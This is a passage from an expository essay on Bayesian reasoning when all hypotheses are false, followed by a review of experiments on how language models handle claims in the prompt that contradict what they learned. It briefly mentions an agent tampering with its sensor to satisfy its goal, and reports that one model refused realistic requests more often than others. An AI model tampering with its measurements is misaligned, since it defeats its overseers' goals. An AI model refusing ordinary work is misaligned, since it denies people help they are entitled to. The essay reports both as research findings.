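where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. It measures how much a predictor loses by using p instead of q. If the predictor pays the same logarithmic penalty as a language model in pretraining, then D(q ‖ p) is the average extra penalty per observation.

For the fair coin, the divergence is about 0.020 for a bias of 0.6 and 0.087 for a bias of 0.3. The difference is 0.0668 per toss, or 6.68 over 100 tosses, and e^6.68 is about 793. The odds grow exponentially with the number of tosses, so even a small difference between two false hypotheses eventually makes the learner nearly certain of the one with the smaller divergence.

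"Closest" here means having the smallest divergence. If the true bias were 0.1, a hypothesis of 0.3 would be closer than a hypothesis of 0, even though 0 is numerically nearer. A bias of 0 makes heads impossible, so its divergence is infinite, and the first head would eliminate it.

The closest hypothesis may also give a poor answer to the question someone cares about. If asked whether the coin favours heads, the learner would say yes with near-certainty. Gelman and Shalizi warn that misspecification can affect the quantities a scientist cares about anywhere from not at all to profoundly.

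Sometimes the learner never settles. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner's only two hypotheses are that the chance of heads is 0.4 or 0.6, which are equally close to the truth. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on how far heads are ahead of tails. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 either way is typical, and it gives odds of about 4 × 10^17 to 1. Because the lead keeps switching between heads and tails, the learner will be almost certain of 0.6, then almost certain of 0.4, and so on forever.

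*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006), by Kleijn and van der Vaart, later extended Berk's result to much richer sets of hypotheses and described how fast the posterior concentrates near the closest one. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013), by Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, uses examples to show that this concentration requires more assumptions than statisticians usually make.

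Bayes' rule gives the learner no sign that its hypotheses are all false. Before the first toss, the learner is certain that one of the two is true and that enough tosses will show which. The odds of 793 to 1 compare the two hypotheses but do not measure how well either fits the tosses.

### Checking predictions against the data

Gelman and Shalizi propose measuring the fit directly with a posterior predictive check. The statistician updates the model on the data as usual, then uses it to simulate many new data sets of the same size and checks whether the real data look like the simulated ones. To quantify the match, the statistician chooses a summary of the data, T, and calculates how often the simulated T is at least as extreme as the real one.

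For the coin, T can be the number of heads. A bias of 0.6 predicts 60 heads in 100 tosses, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 4.9. The real count of 50 is 2.0 standard deviations below that, and only about 3% of simulations would produce so few heads. After 1,000 tosses and 500 heads, the gap is 6.5 standard deviations, which would happen by chance about once in ten billion tries. These 1,000 tosses therefore show that 0.6 is wrong, even though they also make the learner almost certain of it.

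The statistician can do this without another hypothesis in mind. Gelman and Shalizi point out that physicists knew Newtonian physics was in serious trouble before anyone had developed relativity or quantum mechanics. This is compatible with Kuhn's argument that scientists do not abandon a paradigm until they have a replacement, because the physicists had good reason to doubt Newtonian physics before they could revise it.

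A check can also suggest what to try next. Gelman and his colleagues modelled American voting on the assumption that income affected votes equally in every state. Graphs of the fitted model against survey data showed this was wrong, so they let the effect vary by state, without ever calculating the probability that either model was true. They then found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

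Predictive checks can miss a wrong assumption because someone has to choose what to check. Suppose a learner believes that a coin is fair and that its tosses are independent, but the coin alternates perfectly between heads and tails. After 100 tosses it has landed heads 50 times, as the learner expected, so checking the number of heads reveals no problem. Counting the switches between heads and tails would reveal it, because there are 99, and independent tosses of a fair coin would produce about 50, with a standard deviation of 5.

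The statistician also has to decide which failures matter. If the true bias were 0.599, a few million tosses would be enough to reject 0.6, although the difference is too small to affect most decisions. A failed check also doesn't determine how much credence to take away from a model, or which hypotheses should receive it. If the data were 2.0 standard deviations from the model's prediction, a reasonable person could either ignore the result or start looking for another hypothesis.

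Gelman and Shalizi accept that these judgments lie outside Bayesian inference. They compare the Bayesian learner to an agent working for a statistician, who has to monitor it because it cannot recognise when all its hypotheses are wrong. An artificial learner working alone would also have to do the statistician's job. According to a contributor to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), Gelman acknowledges that this philosophy is underdeveloped.

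### Leaving room for unknown theories

Another option is to give the learner a catch-all hypothesis from the start. For example, it could assign a prior of 49.5% to each of the two coin biases it already considers and 1% to the coin having some other bias, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Under the catch-all, every number of heads from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so the probability of exactly 50 is 1/101, or 0.99%. Under a bias of 0.6, it is 1.03%, so 100 tosses barely distinguish the two. The learner's credence in the catch-all rises to about 1.9%, mainly because the learner has nearly ruled out a bias of 0.3. If half the tosses continue to land heads, the catch-all becomes as probable as a bias of 0.6 after about 320 tosses. After 1,000 tosses, it is about 585,000 times as probable.

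The catch-all gains probability slowly because it spreads its predictions over every possible bias. But including it does the learner little harm. If the bias really were 0.6 and the coin landed heads 60 times in 100, the catch-all's probability would fall to about 0.25%.

In this example, however, the "unknown" hypothesis still specifies that the coin has a bias, so the learner can calculate how probable any result would be without knowing what the bias is. A real catch-all would also have to cover coins that alternate, a tosser who cheats, and possibilities that nobody has thought of. There is no way to work out how probable 50 heads would be if every theory anyone has considered were false.

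The philosopher Abner Shimony therefore suggested in 1970 that reasoners should not give the catch-all a numerical prior. In 1992, the philosopher of science John Earman described how a new theory could be "shaved off" from the catch-all, taking part of its probability and leaving the probabilities of the other theories unchanged. But he worried that later theories would start with lower and lower probabilities. If the catch-all began at 10% and each new theory took half of what was left, the tenth would start at about 0.01%. He also doubted that shaving off could describe a scientific revolution, in which the new theory may be radically different from anything before it.

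Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, illustrate the problem with a food inspector who orders five dishes in a restaurant and tests each one for *Salmonella*. The inspector assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen follows the rules and 20% if it doesn't. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of 10^−10 for a good kitchen and 0.00032 for a bad one, so the evidence favours a bad kitchen by 3.2 million to 1. But five positives would be very surprising even in a bad kitchen, and the inspector begins to wonder whether the test strips are contaminated. Contaminated strips would make five positives certain. If the inspector considers contaminated strips and a bad kitchen equally probable before the tests, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable after them.

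Suppose the inspector had given a catch-all hypothesis a 1% prior and divided the rest equally between the two kinds of kitchen. The catch-all's posterior would depend on how probable five positives were under it, ranging from zero if they were impossible to 98% if they were certain. Without that likelihood, the inspector could not say where in that range the posterior should be. Gelman and Shalizi argue for this reason that adding "none of the above" to a list of hypotheses is not a small technical repair.

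Wenmackers and Romeijn's solution, "open-minded Bayesianism", gives the catch-all a prior τ and a likelihood x but assigns neither a value. The reasoner can still compare the explicit hypotheses, because the unknown terms cancel when one posterior is divided by another. When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, the reasoner takes it out of the catch-all, gives it a prior as if it had been explicit from the start, and uses the old evidence to calculate its posterior. The odds between the old hypotheses stay the same. When no new hypothesis is being added, the reasoner can ignore the catch-all and treat every credence as conditional on one of the explicit hypotheses being true.

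This avoids Earman's worry about dwindling priors, because the catch-all never has a definite amount of probability to use up. But the reasoner then has only conditional beliefs, a drawback Wenmackers and Romeijn accept. The inspector can say that if one of the three hypotheses is true, it is almost certainly contaminated strips, but not how likely it is that one of them is true. The inspector needs that probability to decide whether to keep looking. Their theory also doesn't specify when the reasoner should look for a new hypothesis, though a predictive check could help with this.

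A standard Bayesian learner whose hypotheses include the truth will eventually predict almost as well as if it had known the truth from the start. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's learner loses this guarantee.

*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* warns of an endless supply of false hypotheses that fit past data too well. After 100 tosses, someone could propose that the coin was bound to produce exactly the sequence it did. This hypothesis gives the data a probability of 1, while a bias of 0.6 gives them about 10^−31. The next toss may refute it, but someone could then propose another that fits all 101 tosses. The suggested repair is to give a new hypothesis no credit for evidence that came in before anyone proposed it. That would remove the advantage of fitting a hypothesis to past data, but the inspector would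 then have to test more dishes before blaming the strips.

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which people discover possibilities they had never considered. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, derive a rule for such discoveries from assumptions about how people choose. Under reverse Bayesianism, adding a possibility leaves the odds between the existing ones unchanged, just as ruling out a possibility under Bayes' rule leaves the odds between the remaining ones unchanged. Suppose someone gives heads and tails 50% each and then realises that the coin could land on its edge. If they give the edge 1%, heads and tails fall to 49.5% each.

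The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get. Keeping the old odds can also be a mistake, because a discovery may itself be evidence. A detective who suspects the butler and the cook equally, and then finds a secret passage from the kitchen to the scene of the crime, should suspect the cook more. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) relax the theory so that a discovery can rule out some of the old possibilities. Karni and Vierø (2014) model people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine and who take this into account when they choose. Such a person's choices reveal something like a credence in the catch-all, even though the person cannot describe what it contains.

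### Putting every computable theory on the list

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed the more ambitious remedy of including every hypothesis that a computer could calculate. Each hypothesis is a program for an idealised computer that can run any program, and its initial weight is the probability that random coin flips would produce it. A program of n bits has probability 2^−n, so short programs get more weight than long ones. The learner predicts by averaging over all the programs and updates their weights by Bayes' rule.

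Such a mixture has a guarantee that holds even if every hypothesis in it is false. A learner that gives a hypothesis h a prior of π(h) assigns any sequence of data at least π(h) times the probability that h assigns to it. The learner's total penalty therefore never exceeds h's by more than −ln π(h), however long the sequence is. This bound is 4.6 for the coin learner's 1% catch-all and about 69 for a program of 100 bits. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, compares the hypotheses to experts. The learner trusts each expert a little at first, then increasingly trusts those who predict well.

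But this guarantee covers only the learner's predictions. Demski and Garrabrant note that if the truth is not in the mixture, the learner's credences may swing back and forth forever or be badly calibrated, and the learner may be wrong about averages, hidden quantities and what causes what. Gelman and Shalizi add that guarantees of this kind apply only to the learner's performance on past data, not to cases it has yet to see.

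No computer can run Solomonoff's mixture, because that would require working out what every program does, which no program can do. For the same reason, the mixture is not one of its own hypotheses. Those hypotheses cover every computable world, but not a world in which someone else is using Solomonoff's method.

### Learners inside the world they study

Statisticians call a learning problem realizable if the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent that is part of the world it studies usually cannot assume that its problem is realizable. To model the world in full detail, it would have to model itself in full detail, and that model alone would be as large as the agent.

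Even an agent with unlimited memory would still face some difficulties, because its beliefs can change the things they describe. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of a road that is still under construction. If the builders see the map and deliberately build the road somewhere else, no map can be right.

A learner's assumptions can also be wrong when it plays a game against another learner. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other is using a strategy from a certain list. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) explains that a strategy that does well against everything on the list may not be on it. If Alice uses such a strategy, Bob's assumption about her is false. Researchers have found a general way to make the two sets of assumptions consistent, but it requires agents with unlimited computing power.

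A learner can also have the right theory and not know what follows from it. Standard Bayesian theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Anyone who accepted the axioms of arithmetic would then already know that 2^136,279,841 − 1 is prime, which GIMPS, a distributed computing project, had to discover by computation. A learner without this knowledge could simply update on each new proof, but Demski and Garrabrant note that no computable set of credences can agree with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. Such a learner is therefore misspecified from the start, and its credences can swing wildly.

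### Theories that leave some questions open

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, an approach in which a hypothesis can describe only part of the world. They first set it out online in 2020, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. One of their examples is a sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0 and the others could be anything. A standard Bayesian hypothesis would have to give the other bits definite probabilities. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, here all those in which every second bit is 0.

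The agent then chooses the action with the best guaranteed result. Suppose it can bet on each bit, winning $3 if it is right and losing $2 if it is wrong. It bets on 0 for every second bit and wins. It declines to bet on the others, because some distribution in the set would make it lose. A Bayesian who assigned a 50% probability to each value of those bits would accept, expecting to gain 50 cents per bet. If an opponent could predict the Bayesian's bets and choose the bits to make them wrong, the Bayesian would lose $2 every time.

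In symbols, a hypothesis h gives each action x a set h(x) of probability distributions over outcomes y, and r(x, y) is the reward. The guaranteed value of the action is

v(x) = min over P in h(x) of E_P[r(x, y)],

the lowest average reward that any distribution in the set allows. The best guarantee, V, is the largest v(x) that any action offers. A learner doesn't know at first which hypothesis is true, so researchers measure its regret, which is the difference between T × V for the true hypothesis and the total reward that the learner can expect over T rounds.

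One of the hypotheses still has to be true, but it can be incomplete. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities may describe the robot's own movements and the objects around it fairly well, but not the people, who may also react to what it did earlier. A hypothesis could describe the objects precisely and only set limits on what the people might do.

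Choosing by the worst case doesn't require an agent to act as if it will die in the next minute, because the agent assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open. A hypothesis can limit the probability of such a disaster, and the agent can learn that the limit holds. But an agent with vague hypotheses will still be too cautious, passing up bets that a well-informed gambler would take. The regret bounds also compare the learner only with the best guaranteed result, which can be worse than the best result it could have achieved.

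Computation is another obstacle. Appel and Kosoy prove that, for one class of problems, regret grows roughly in proportion to √T, where T is the number of rounds. The average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, roughly halving each time T quadruples. But their algorithm is not computationally efficient. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found a special case in which an efficient algorithm achieves the same growth rate. They also proved that several slight generalisations are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for any of them would also give efficient algorithms for a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

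### Goals that depend on an abandoned theory

A learner that acts on its beliefs faces another problem when it changes its theory, because its goals may be defined in the old theory's terms. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things and states that a theory refers to. De Blanc imagines a machine whose goal is to keep part of a room at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms, as in classical physics. If the machine adopts a quantum theory that does not include atoms as distinct objects, it no longer has a clear way to tell whether it is achieving that goal.

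The programmers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of the machine's sensor readings, which do not depend on any theory. But de Blanc points out that they care about the room's temperature, not the reading, and that tampering with the thermometer might be easier than changing the temperature.

de Blanc's own proposal is to translate the goal. The method looks for a mapping between the states of the two theories that makes their predictions match as closely as possible, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. In a small test, an agent believed that it was in a corridor with four positions and wanted to stand at the right-hand end. It then learned that there were five. The best mapping matched the two ends of the new corridor with the two ends of the old one, and divided the middle position almost equally between the two old middle positions. The agent's goal was therefore still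 to stand at the right-hand end.

This was an easy case, since both theories described a corridor with two ends. The method works only for theories with a finite number of states, and is too slow for large ones. de Blanc offered it as a starting point, not a solution. The problem may be less severe in practice. Demski and Garrabrant observe that people value things that exist only in high-level descriptions of the world, so their values can survive a revolution in physics, just as someone who wants a warm room still wants one after learning quantum mechanics.

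### What carries over to a neural network

A language model gives each token a score z, which can be any number, and turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

P(token i) = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Since e^z is always positive, no token ever gets a probability of exactly zero, apart from rounding errors. The same is true of any text that the model could produce, including "Andy Burnham is prime minister". So a language model obeys something like Cromwell's rule without anyone having to enforce it.

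Giving every sequence a positive probability offers less protection than it seems to. The learner that allowed only biases of 0.3 and 0.6 did this for every sequence of heads and tails, but it could never conclude that the coin was fair because it had no hypothesis of a fair coin. A language model may likewise give some probability to a sentence that states a new theory without being able to work out what the theory predicts. Evidence for the theory would then do little to raise the sentence's probability.

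Berk's theorem also has a rough counterpart in pretraining. A model's average penalty is the sum of a part that no predictor could avoid and the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the training distribution and the model's predictions. Reducing the penalty therefore pushes the model towards the best approximation of the training distribution that its design allows. But training produces a single set of weights, not a posterior over hypotheses. The training distribution also includes any mistakes that the people who wrote the text share.

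A language model has an advantage over the coin learner because its list of hypotheses isn't fixed. It can write down a new one while it reasons and work out what would follow, as the inspector did with the test strips. It also calculates how probable each token in its context was, which gives it information it could use for a predictive check. A model that expected stories about Prime Minister Starmer could detect that stories about Prime Minister Burnham were very improbable, though it would still have to decide how to explain them. Experiments are needed to find out how closely models follow Bayes' rule in such cases.

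A model can write down the right hypothesis only if it can build that hypothesis from concepts it already has. Any model that has the concept of a fraction can describe a fair coin. Einstein's theory of gravity needed a geometry of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann had worked out in 1854. A model trained on everything in print by 1907 could have had this geometry, but it would have lacked the idea of using it to describe gravity.

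## Experiments that contradict the model in the prompt

To test whether a language model will give up something it learned, researchers can put a contradictory claim in the prompt. Suppose a model answers that Keir Starmer is prime minister. A researcher adds a news story about Prime Minister Burnham, asks again, and sees whether the answer changes. A contradiction between the context and the model's background knowledge is called a knowledge conflict.

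These experiments are easy to run and show clearly what makes a model follow a passage. They show less about whether the model doubts its own knowledge, because it can repeat what it has just read without believing it. The right response also depends on whether the passage is good evidence. A model should follow an accurate story about Burnham, but most experimenters use false passages, which are easy to produce in bulk. A model that followed every passage would look gullible in those tests, though the same behavior would look open-minded if the passages were true.

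### The basic method and an early contradiction

A typical experiment has three steps. The researcher asks a question with no passage and records the model's answer. The researcher then inserts a passage that supports a different answer and asks again. After repeating this for hundreds or thousands of questions, the researcher counts how often the model keeps its own answer and how often it adopts the passage's. A common summary is the memorization ratio:

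M = own answers / (own answers + passage's answers)

If a model keeps its own answer 30 times, adopts the passage's answer 50 times and gives some other response 20 times, M is 30/(30 + 50), or 37.5%. M excludes the 20 other responses, but any in which the model says it is unsure may be the best evidence of doubt.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, used this ratio to study T5, a model Google released in 2019. They trained T5 to answer questions from a passage, then had a program replace the answer wherever it occurred. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When they asked whom the United States had fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. A model trained on questions from web searches kept the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on questions about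 news articles did so up to 75%. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, puts the overall figure at about 47% across seven models.

Longpre and colleagues counted this as a mistake because they wanted a system that would answer from its documents. Further training on altered passages almost eliminated it, though a model that always follows its documents has not learned to judge whether they are right. They also found a faint sign of doubt. In 64 to 74% of cases, depending on the question set, compared with the 50% expected by chance, the model gave its answer a lower probability after reading the altered passage than after reading the original.

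Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the substitutions were too crude to believe. Replacing "Washington D.C." with "London", for example, produces a passage in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. after reading it. So they had ChatGPT write a new passage in support of each false answer, and used another model to check that the passage supported it. They also dropped any question on which the tested model changed its answer after reading its own earlier explanation, since it probably had no firm belief to contradict. With these fluent passages, models adopted the false answer about 96% of the time, according to Jeripity Venkata.

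The two figures come from different models and different questions, so they do not by themselves show that fluency made the difference. Xie and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the passage matters, because they tried both kinds on the same models. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) made a similar comparison on 31 models in *Memory vs. Context?*. Replacing a one-sentence false claim with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens raised the probability of the false answer in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points.

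But coherence is only part of the explanation. In the Pythia family, placing an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the false claim about a capital city and the question had a comparable effect, raising one model's rate of following the claim from 29% to 93%. In other families, the same kind of filler often lowered the rate.

Xie and colleagues also gave models one passage supporting the learned answer together with one opposing it. The models mostly kept the learned answer, which the researchers called confirmation bias. But under Bayes' rule, two equally good passages on opposite sides leave a reasoner's credences unchanged. The models were biased only if they gave the opposing passage less weight than it deserved, and counting their answers cannot show whether they did.

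### What the model takes its task to be

Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier researchers mixed up three situations, or "regimes": a model only reads a document, it has to weigh the document against an answer it has already given, or it has instructions about which source to use. Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about films and books, using one-sentence documents that, for instance, named the wrong director for a film.

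When given only the document, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. The document stated the false claim in bare sentences, so it seems that a false claim does not have to be well argued for a model to repeat it, as long as nothing around it shows that it is false.

In another version, each model answered the question first, and the researcher then said that a new source disagreed. Claude now adopted the false answer 85.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 84.0% and DeepSeek V3 only 53.4%. Most of the models resisted more on well-known subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page visits. GPT-5.5 switched on 94.6% of the questions about obscure subjects and 71.0% of those about famous ones. This resistance depended on the model having given the answer itself in an earlier turn. When the researcher only told GPT-5.5 what it had previously answered, it followed the document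 98.2% of the time.

A good reasoner would also resist contradiction more on facts it knows well. Suppose that a source is right 90% of the time and that all wrong names are equally likely. A model that was 95% sure of a different answer should still prefer its own after reading the source, with a credence of about 66%, against 31% for the source's answer. A model that was only 50% sure should switch to the source's answer, with a credence of about 82%. The difference in GPT-5.5's behavior between famous and obscure subjects was therefore in the right direction. But no one can tell whether 71.0% is too high without knowing the model's credences or the reliability of the unnamed "new source". The model's unaided answers were also right only 62% of the time, so on many questions it had no correct belief to defend.

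Instructions had by far the largest effect. Jeripity Venkata gave the models 100 of the questions with the same false documents, and told them either to use only the document or to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. Under the first instruction, all five models followed the document essentially every time. Under the second, GPT-5.5 followed it 6% of the time, Claude 8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%, Llama 4 Maverick 51% and DeepSeek V3 71%. So when GPT-5.5 repeated the document 98.4% of the time, it still had the learned answer and would give it when asked.

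In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) make the correct answer depend on the task. They first identify what a model believes by asking it a question in several wordings, then give it a passage that agrees or disagrees with that belief and set it one of five tasks.

| Task | Right response when a passage contradicts the model |
|---|---|
| Copy out the sentence that answers the question | The passage's sentence |
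| Answer from the passage alone | The passage's answer |
| Answer from background knowledge alone | The learned answer |
| Combine background knowledge with the passage | Both answers, and an explanation of the conflict |
| Answer from two passages that disagree | Both answers, and an explanation of the conflict |

Conflict between a passage and a model's background knowledge made little difference when the task was to copy from the passage, but it lowered scores whenever the task required knowledge. When GPT-5.2, the strongest of the six models, had to answer from background knowledge, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% with a plausible contradicting passage, and 71.8% with an implausible one. For example, if a model has learned that boulders thrown out by an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction is that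 Mars's gravity caused them, and an implausible one is that they come from a dance party.

Stored knowledge interfered in the other direction too. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from the passage alone, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones that matched its stored knowledge. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues used an older model, GPT-4o, to grade answers against a key. One question was whether people can treat a toothache at home. The key was "yes", and the answer being graded also said yes but recommended motor oil and sandpaper, as the passage did. GPT-4o correctly judged the advice dangerous and marked the answer wrong for that reason, although its task was to compare the answer with the key.

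GPT-5.2 gave up its learned answers far more readily in this experiment than GPT-5.5 did when Jeripity Venkata told it to use its own knowledge. They are different models, and GPT-5.5 was also warned that the document might be wrong. The passages differed too. Sun and colleagues took their plausible contradictions from collections of questions on which real sources disagree, so the passage was often about as likely to be right as the model. GPT-5.2 failed to follow its instructions, but it would have been reasonable to give the passage's answer some credence.

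Researchers also tested the effect of repeating the contradicting passage several times. A second copy of a document adds no evidence, but repetition made models rely on the passage more, sometimes as much as adding a written explanation did. In tasks that called for both answers, the remaining errors tended to favour the answer that appeared more often.

### Size, familiarity and wording

Fouilhé and colleagues studied what makes a model answer from memory rather than from context. They mainly stated a false capital for a country and then asked the model for the capital, using 47,299 prompts they built for 218 countries. They also tested five other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book or founded a company.

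Larger models generally kept the learned answer more often, partly because small models had learned fewer answers. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any of the books without help, so their acceptance of a false author is not evidence that they can set aside what they have learned. The capitals of well-known countries were also harder to override in 17 of the 31 models. This effect disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models, perhaps because their training data covered every country enough for them to learn all the capitals well.

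Post-training had no consistent effect. It made Qwen3 models keep the learned answer less often, by about 13 points on average, but made one version of the Ministral models keep it about 21 points more often. Rephrasing the question changed the rate by up to 95 points in a single model. If the model had a stable credence in the false capital, rephrasing should have had little effect.

The wording of the false claim also matters. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, took 3,462 false claims and worded each in 19 ways. They counted a model as accepting a claim, for example that London is the capital of France, only if it answered yes when asked whether London is the capital and no when asked whether Paris is. They analysed 16 openly available models with between 1 and 30 billion weights, and for each model included only facts that it had answered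 correctly on its own.

No wording should convince a model that London is the capital of France, but some wordings are better evidence than others. A claim attributed to a reference book deserves more weight than one attributed to the user's brother, and a flat assertion deserves more than one hedged with "might be". The models tended to respond in line with these differences. But they were also unusually likely to accept claims that were phrased as commands ("Remember that ..."), written in the tone of an adult talking to a small child, or accompanied by an emotional appeal, though none of these makes a claim more likely to be true.

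Two of the wordings do not test belief. "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France" does not assert that London is the capital of France, so the models were right to ignore it more than most of the other wordings. "Suppose London is the capital of France" was among the more effective wordings. A model that then answers yes to the question about London may have accepted the claim, or it may be reasoning within the supposition, as the user asked. Either way, Du and colleagues count the answer as following the context.

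Larger models and models with post-training generally followed the false claims less often, although Qwen3-8B followed them 18 points more often after post-training. The result on size agrees with that of Fouilhé and colleagues. Larger models of this kind seem to resist false statements more, but an experiment that uses only false statements cannot show whether they also resist true ones.

### Noticing a conflict and mentioning it

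A model that detects a conflict between the prompt and its background knowledge can report it, whichever answer it gives. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro do this. They chose 86 university-level questions in psychology, economics and health that each model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. A language model then wrote a convincing passage arguing for a wrong answer to each question.

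The right response here is to keep the correct answer and tell the user that the passage conflicts with it. In a multiple-choice test that also drew on two older collections of questions, the models mentioned the conflict in only about a third of their responses. They were much more likely to keep the right answer when they mentioned it. Their most common failure was to adopt the passage's answer without comment. Sometimes a model, particularly Gemini or Qwen, pointed out the conflict but still adopted the wrong answer.

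A model can detect a conflict without mentioning it in its answer. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict considerably more often in the reasoning they wrote before answering than in their answers. Many chat services hide that reasoning, so a user would not see a doubt that appeared only there.

Luo and colleagues then embedded the false passages in realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet or updating personal notes. The models nearly always flagged the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. Although a reasoner should be less sure that a plausible claim is false, the models had shown that they knew the correct answers, and users most need warnings about errors they would not spot themselves.

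Claude Sonnet 5 refused the requests more often than the other models, while GPT-5.4 usually did the work and corrected the claim. Counting only how often each model carried out the request would have made GPT-5.4 look more gullible than it was. Whether a model flags a conflict is a better measure of doubt than whether it carries out the request, but it is imperfect, because the models occasionally flagged a conflict in passages written to support the correct answer.

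### Reasoning from a premise the model holds false

When a researcher tells a model to assume something false, the model doesn't have to judge whether the premise deserves belief. It should follow the premise, however absurd. Counterfactual questions therefore test a model's ability to suppose something more cleanly than ordinary knowledge conflicts do.

Some counterfactual questions require setting aside one known fact while using another. To work out which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy, a person has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but remember that the tower is in Paris. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested this combination with yes-or-no questions about causes, on which guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored between 90 and 100% when the premise agreed with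 what they knew. They scored between 60 and 75% when the premise added something new, such as when they were told that heavy rain makes a boy eat vegetables and asked whether rain improves his health. When the premise contradicted their knowledge, they did little better than chance, and asking GPT-4o to reason step by step did not solve the problem.

Some of these errors may be due to the questions. In one example, the model must assume that excessive rain expands deserts and decide whether excessive rain makes cacti grow. The intended answer is yes, because cacti grow in deserts. But a careful reader could answer no, because that much rain would still be too much for a cactus. The premise doesn't specify which other facts should change with it, and the models were invited to extrapolate.

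Yamin and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on an invented network of facts, so post-training for accuracy could not affect the results. When they finetuned these models on counterfactual questions, the models first learned to repeat whatever name appeared in the premise, and never learned to ignore irrelevant premises. But models that saw counterfactual examples throughout pretraining answered nearly all such questions correctly, so the architecture did not prevent them from reasoning from premises that contradicted what they had learned.

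*Better Think Thrice* (2026) offers a related explanation, that large models struggle because they train only on factual data and so never learn what would have happened otherwise. But ordinary pretraining data also includes novels, thought experiments and proofs that start from a false assumption, so this claim is too strong. A weaker explanation is plausible, that models struggle because they rarely see an author change one fact and work out every consequence correctly.

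Stored knowledge can also affect a model's reasoning even when the model doesn't give the remembered answer. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the openings of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. They kept the logic intact, so that parts still added up to their totals and events stayed in order. The right answer was always the one that followed from the altered text. On reasoning questions whose answers had changed, all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower than on the originals.

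Only 1.0 to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers to these questions matched the real-world fact, so recalling the real answer instead of working out the new one explains few of the errors. Familiar names and numbers seem to make the reasoning itself easier, though Tighidet and colleagues leave open why. When they altered only some of the details in each text, accuracy fell until about half the details were invented, then partly recovered as more were changed. A half-invented text gives real people and places a false history, so it contradicts more of a model's background knowledge than a wholly invented one does. Raising the reasoning effort of one model did not close the gap between real and invented texts.

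Longer questions give a model more chances to stray from a premise. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 open-ended questions, including what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. The questions have no single right answer, so they used GPT-5.4 to grade whether each step in an answer followed from the last and whether the answer kept to the premise and covered the important consequences. Its scores agreed fairly well with human graders' scores. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.6 out of 100, and GLM-5.1 scored lowest, at 52.0.

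Among the answers that scored below 60, GPT-5.5 drifted from the premise back to the real world in 14.5%, and the other models did so in 30 to 39%. Every model more often failed to work out properly what would follow from the premise, leaving out or failing to support a causal step in 49 to 70% of these answers.

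## Experiments on how much models change their minds, and why

Counting how often a model switches answers cannot show whether it changed its credence by the right amount, or whether evidence caused the change. A model can change its credence too little in response to good evidence, or too much when someone merely pressures it.

### How far a model should move

Suppose a model is 75% sure of one of two possible answers. An adviser who is right 70% of the time, and whose mistakes have nothing to do with the model's, picks the other one. By Bayes' rule, the model's credence in its own answer should become

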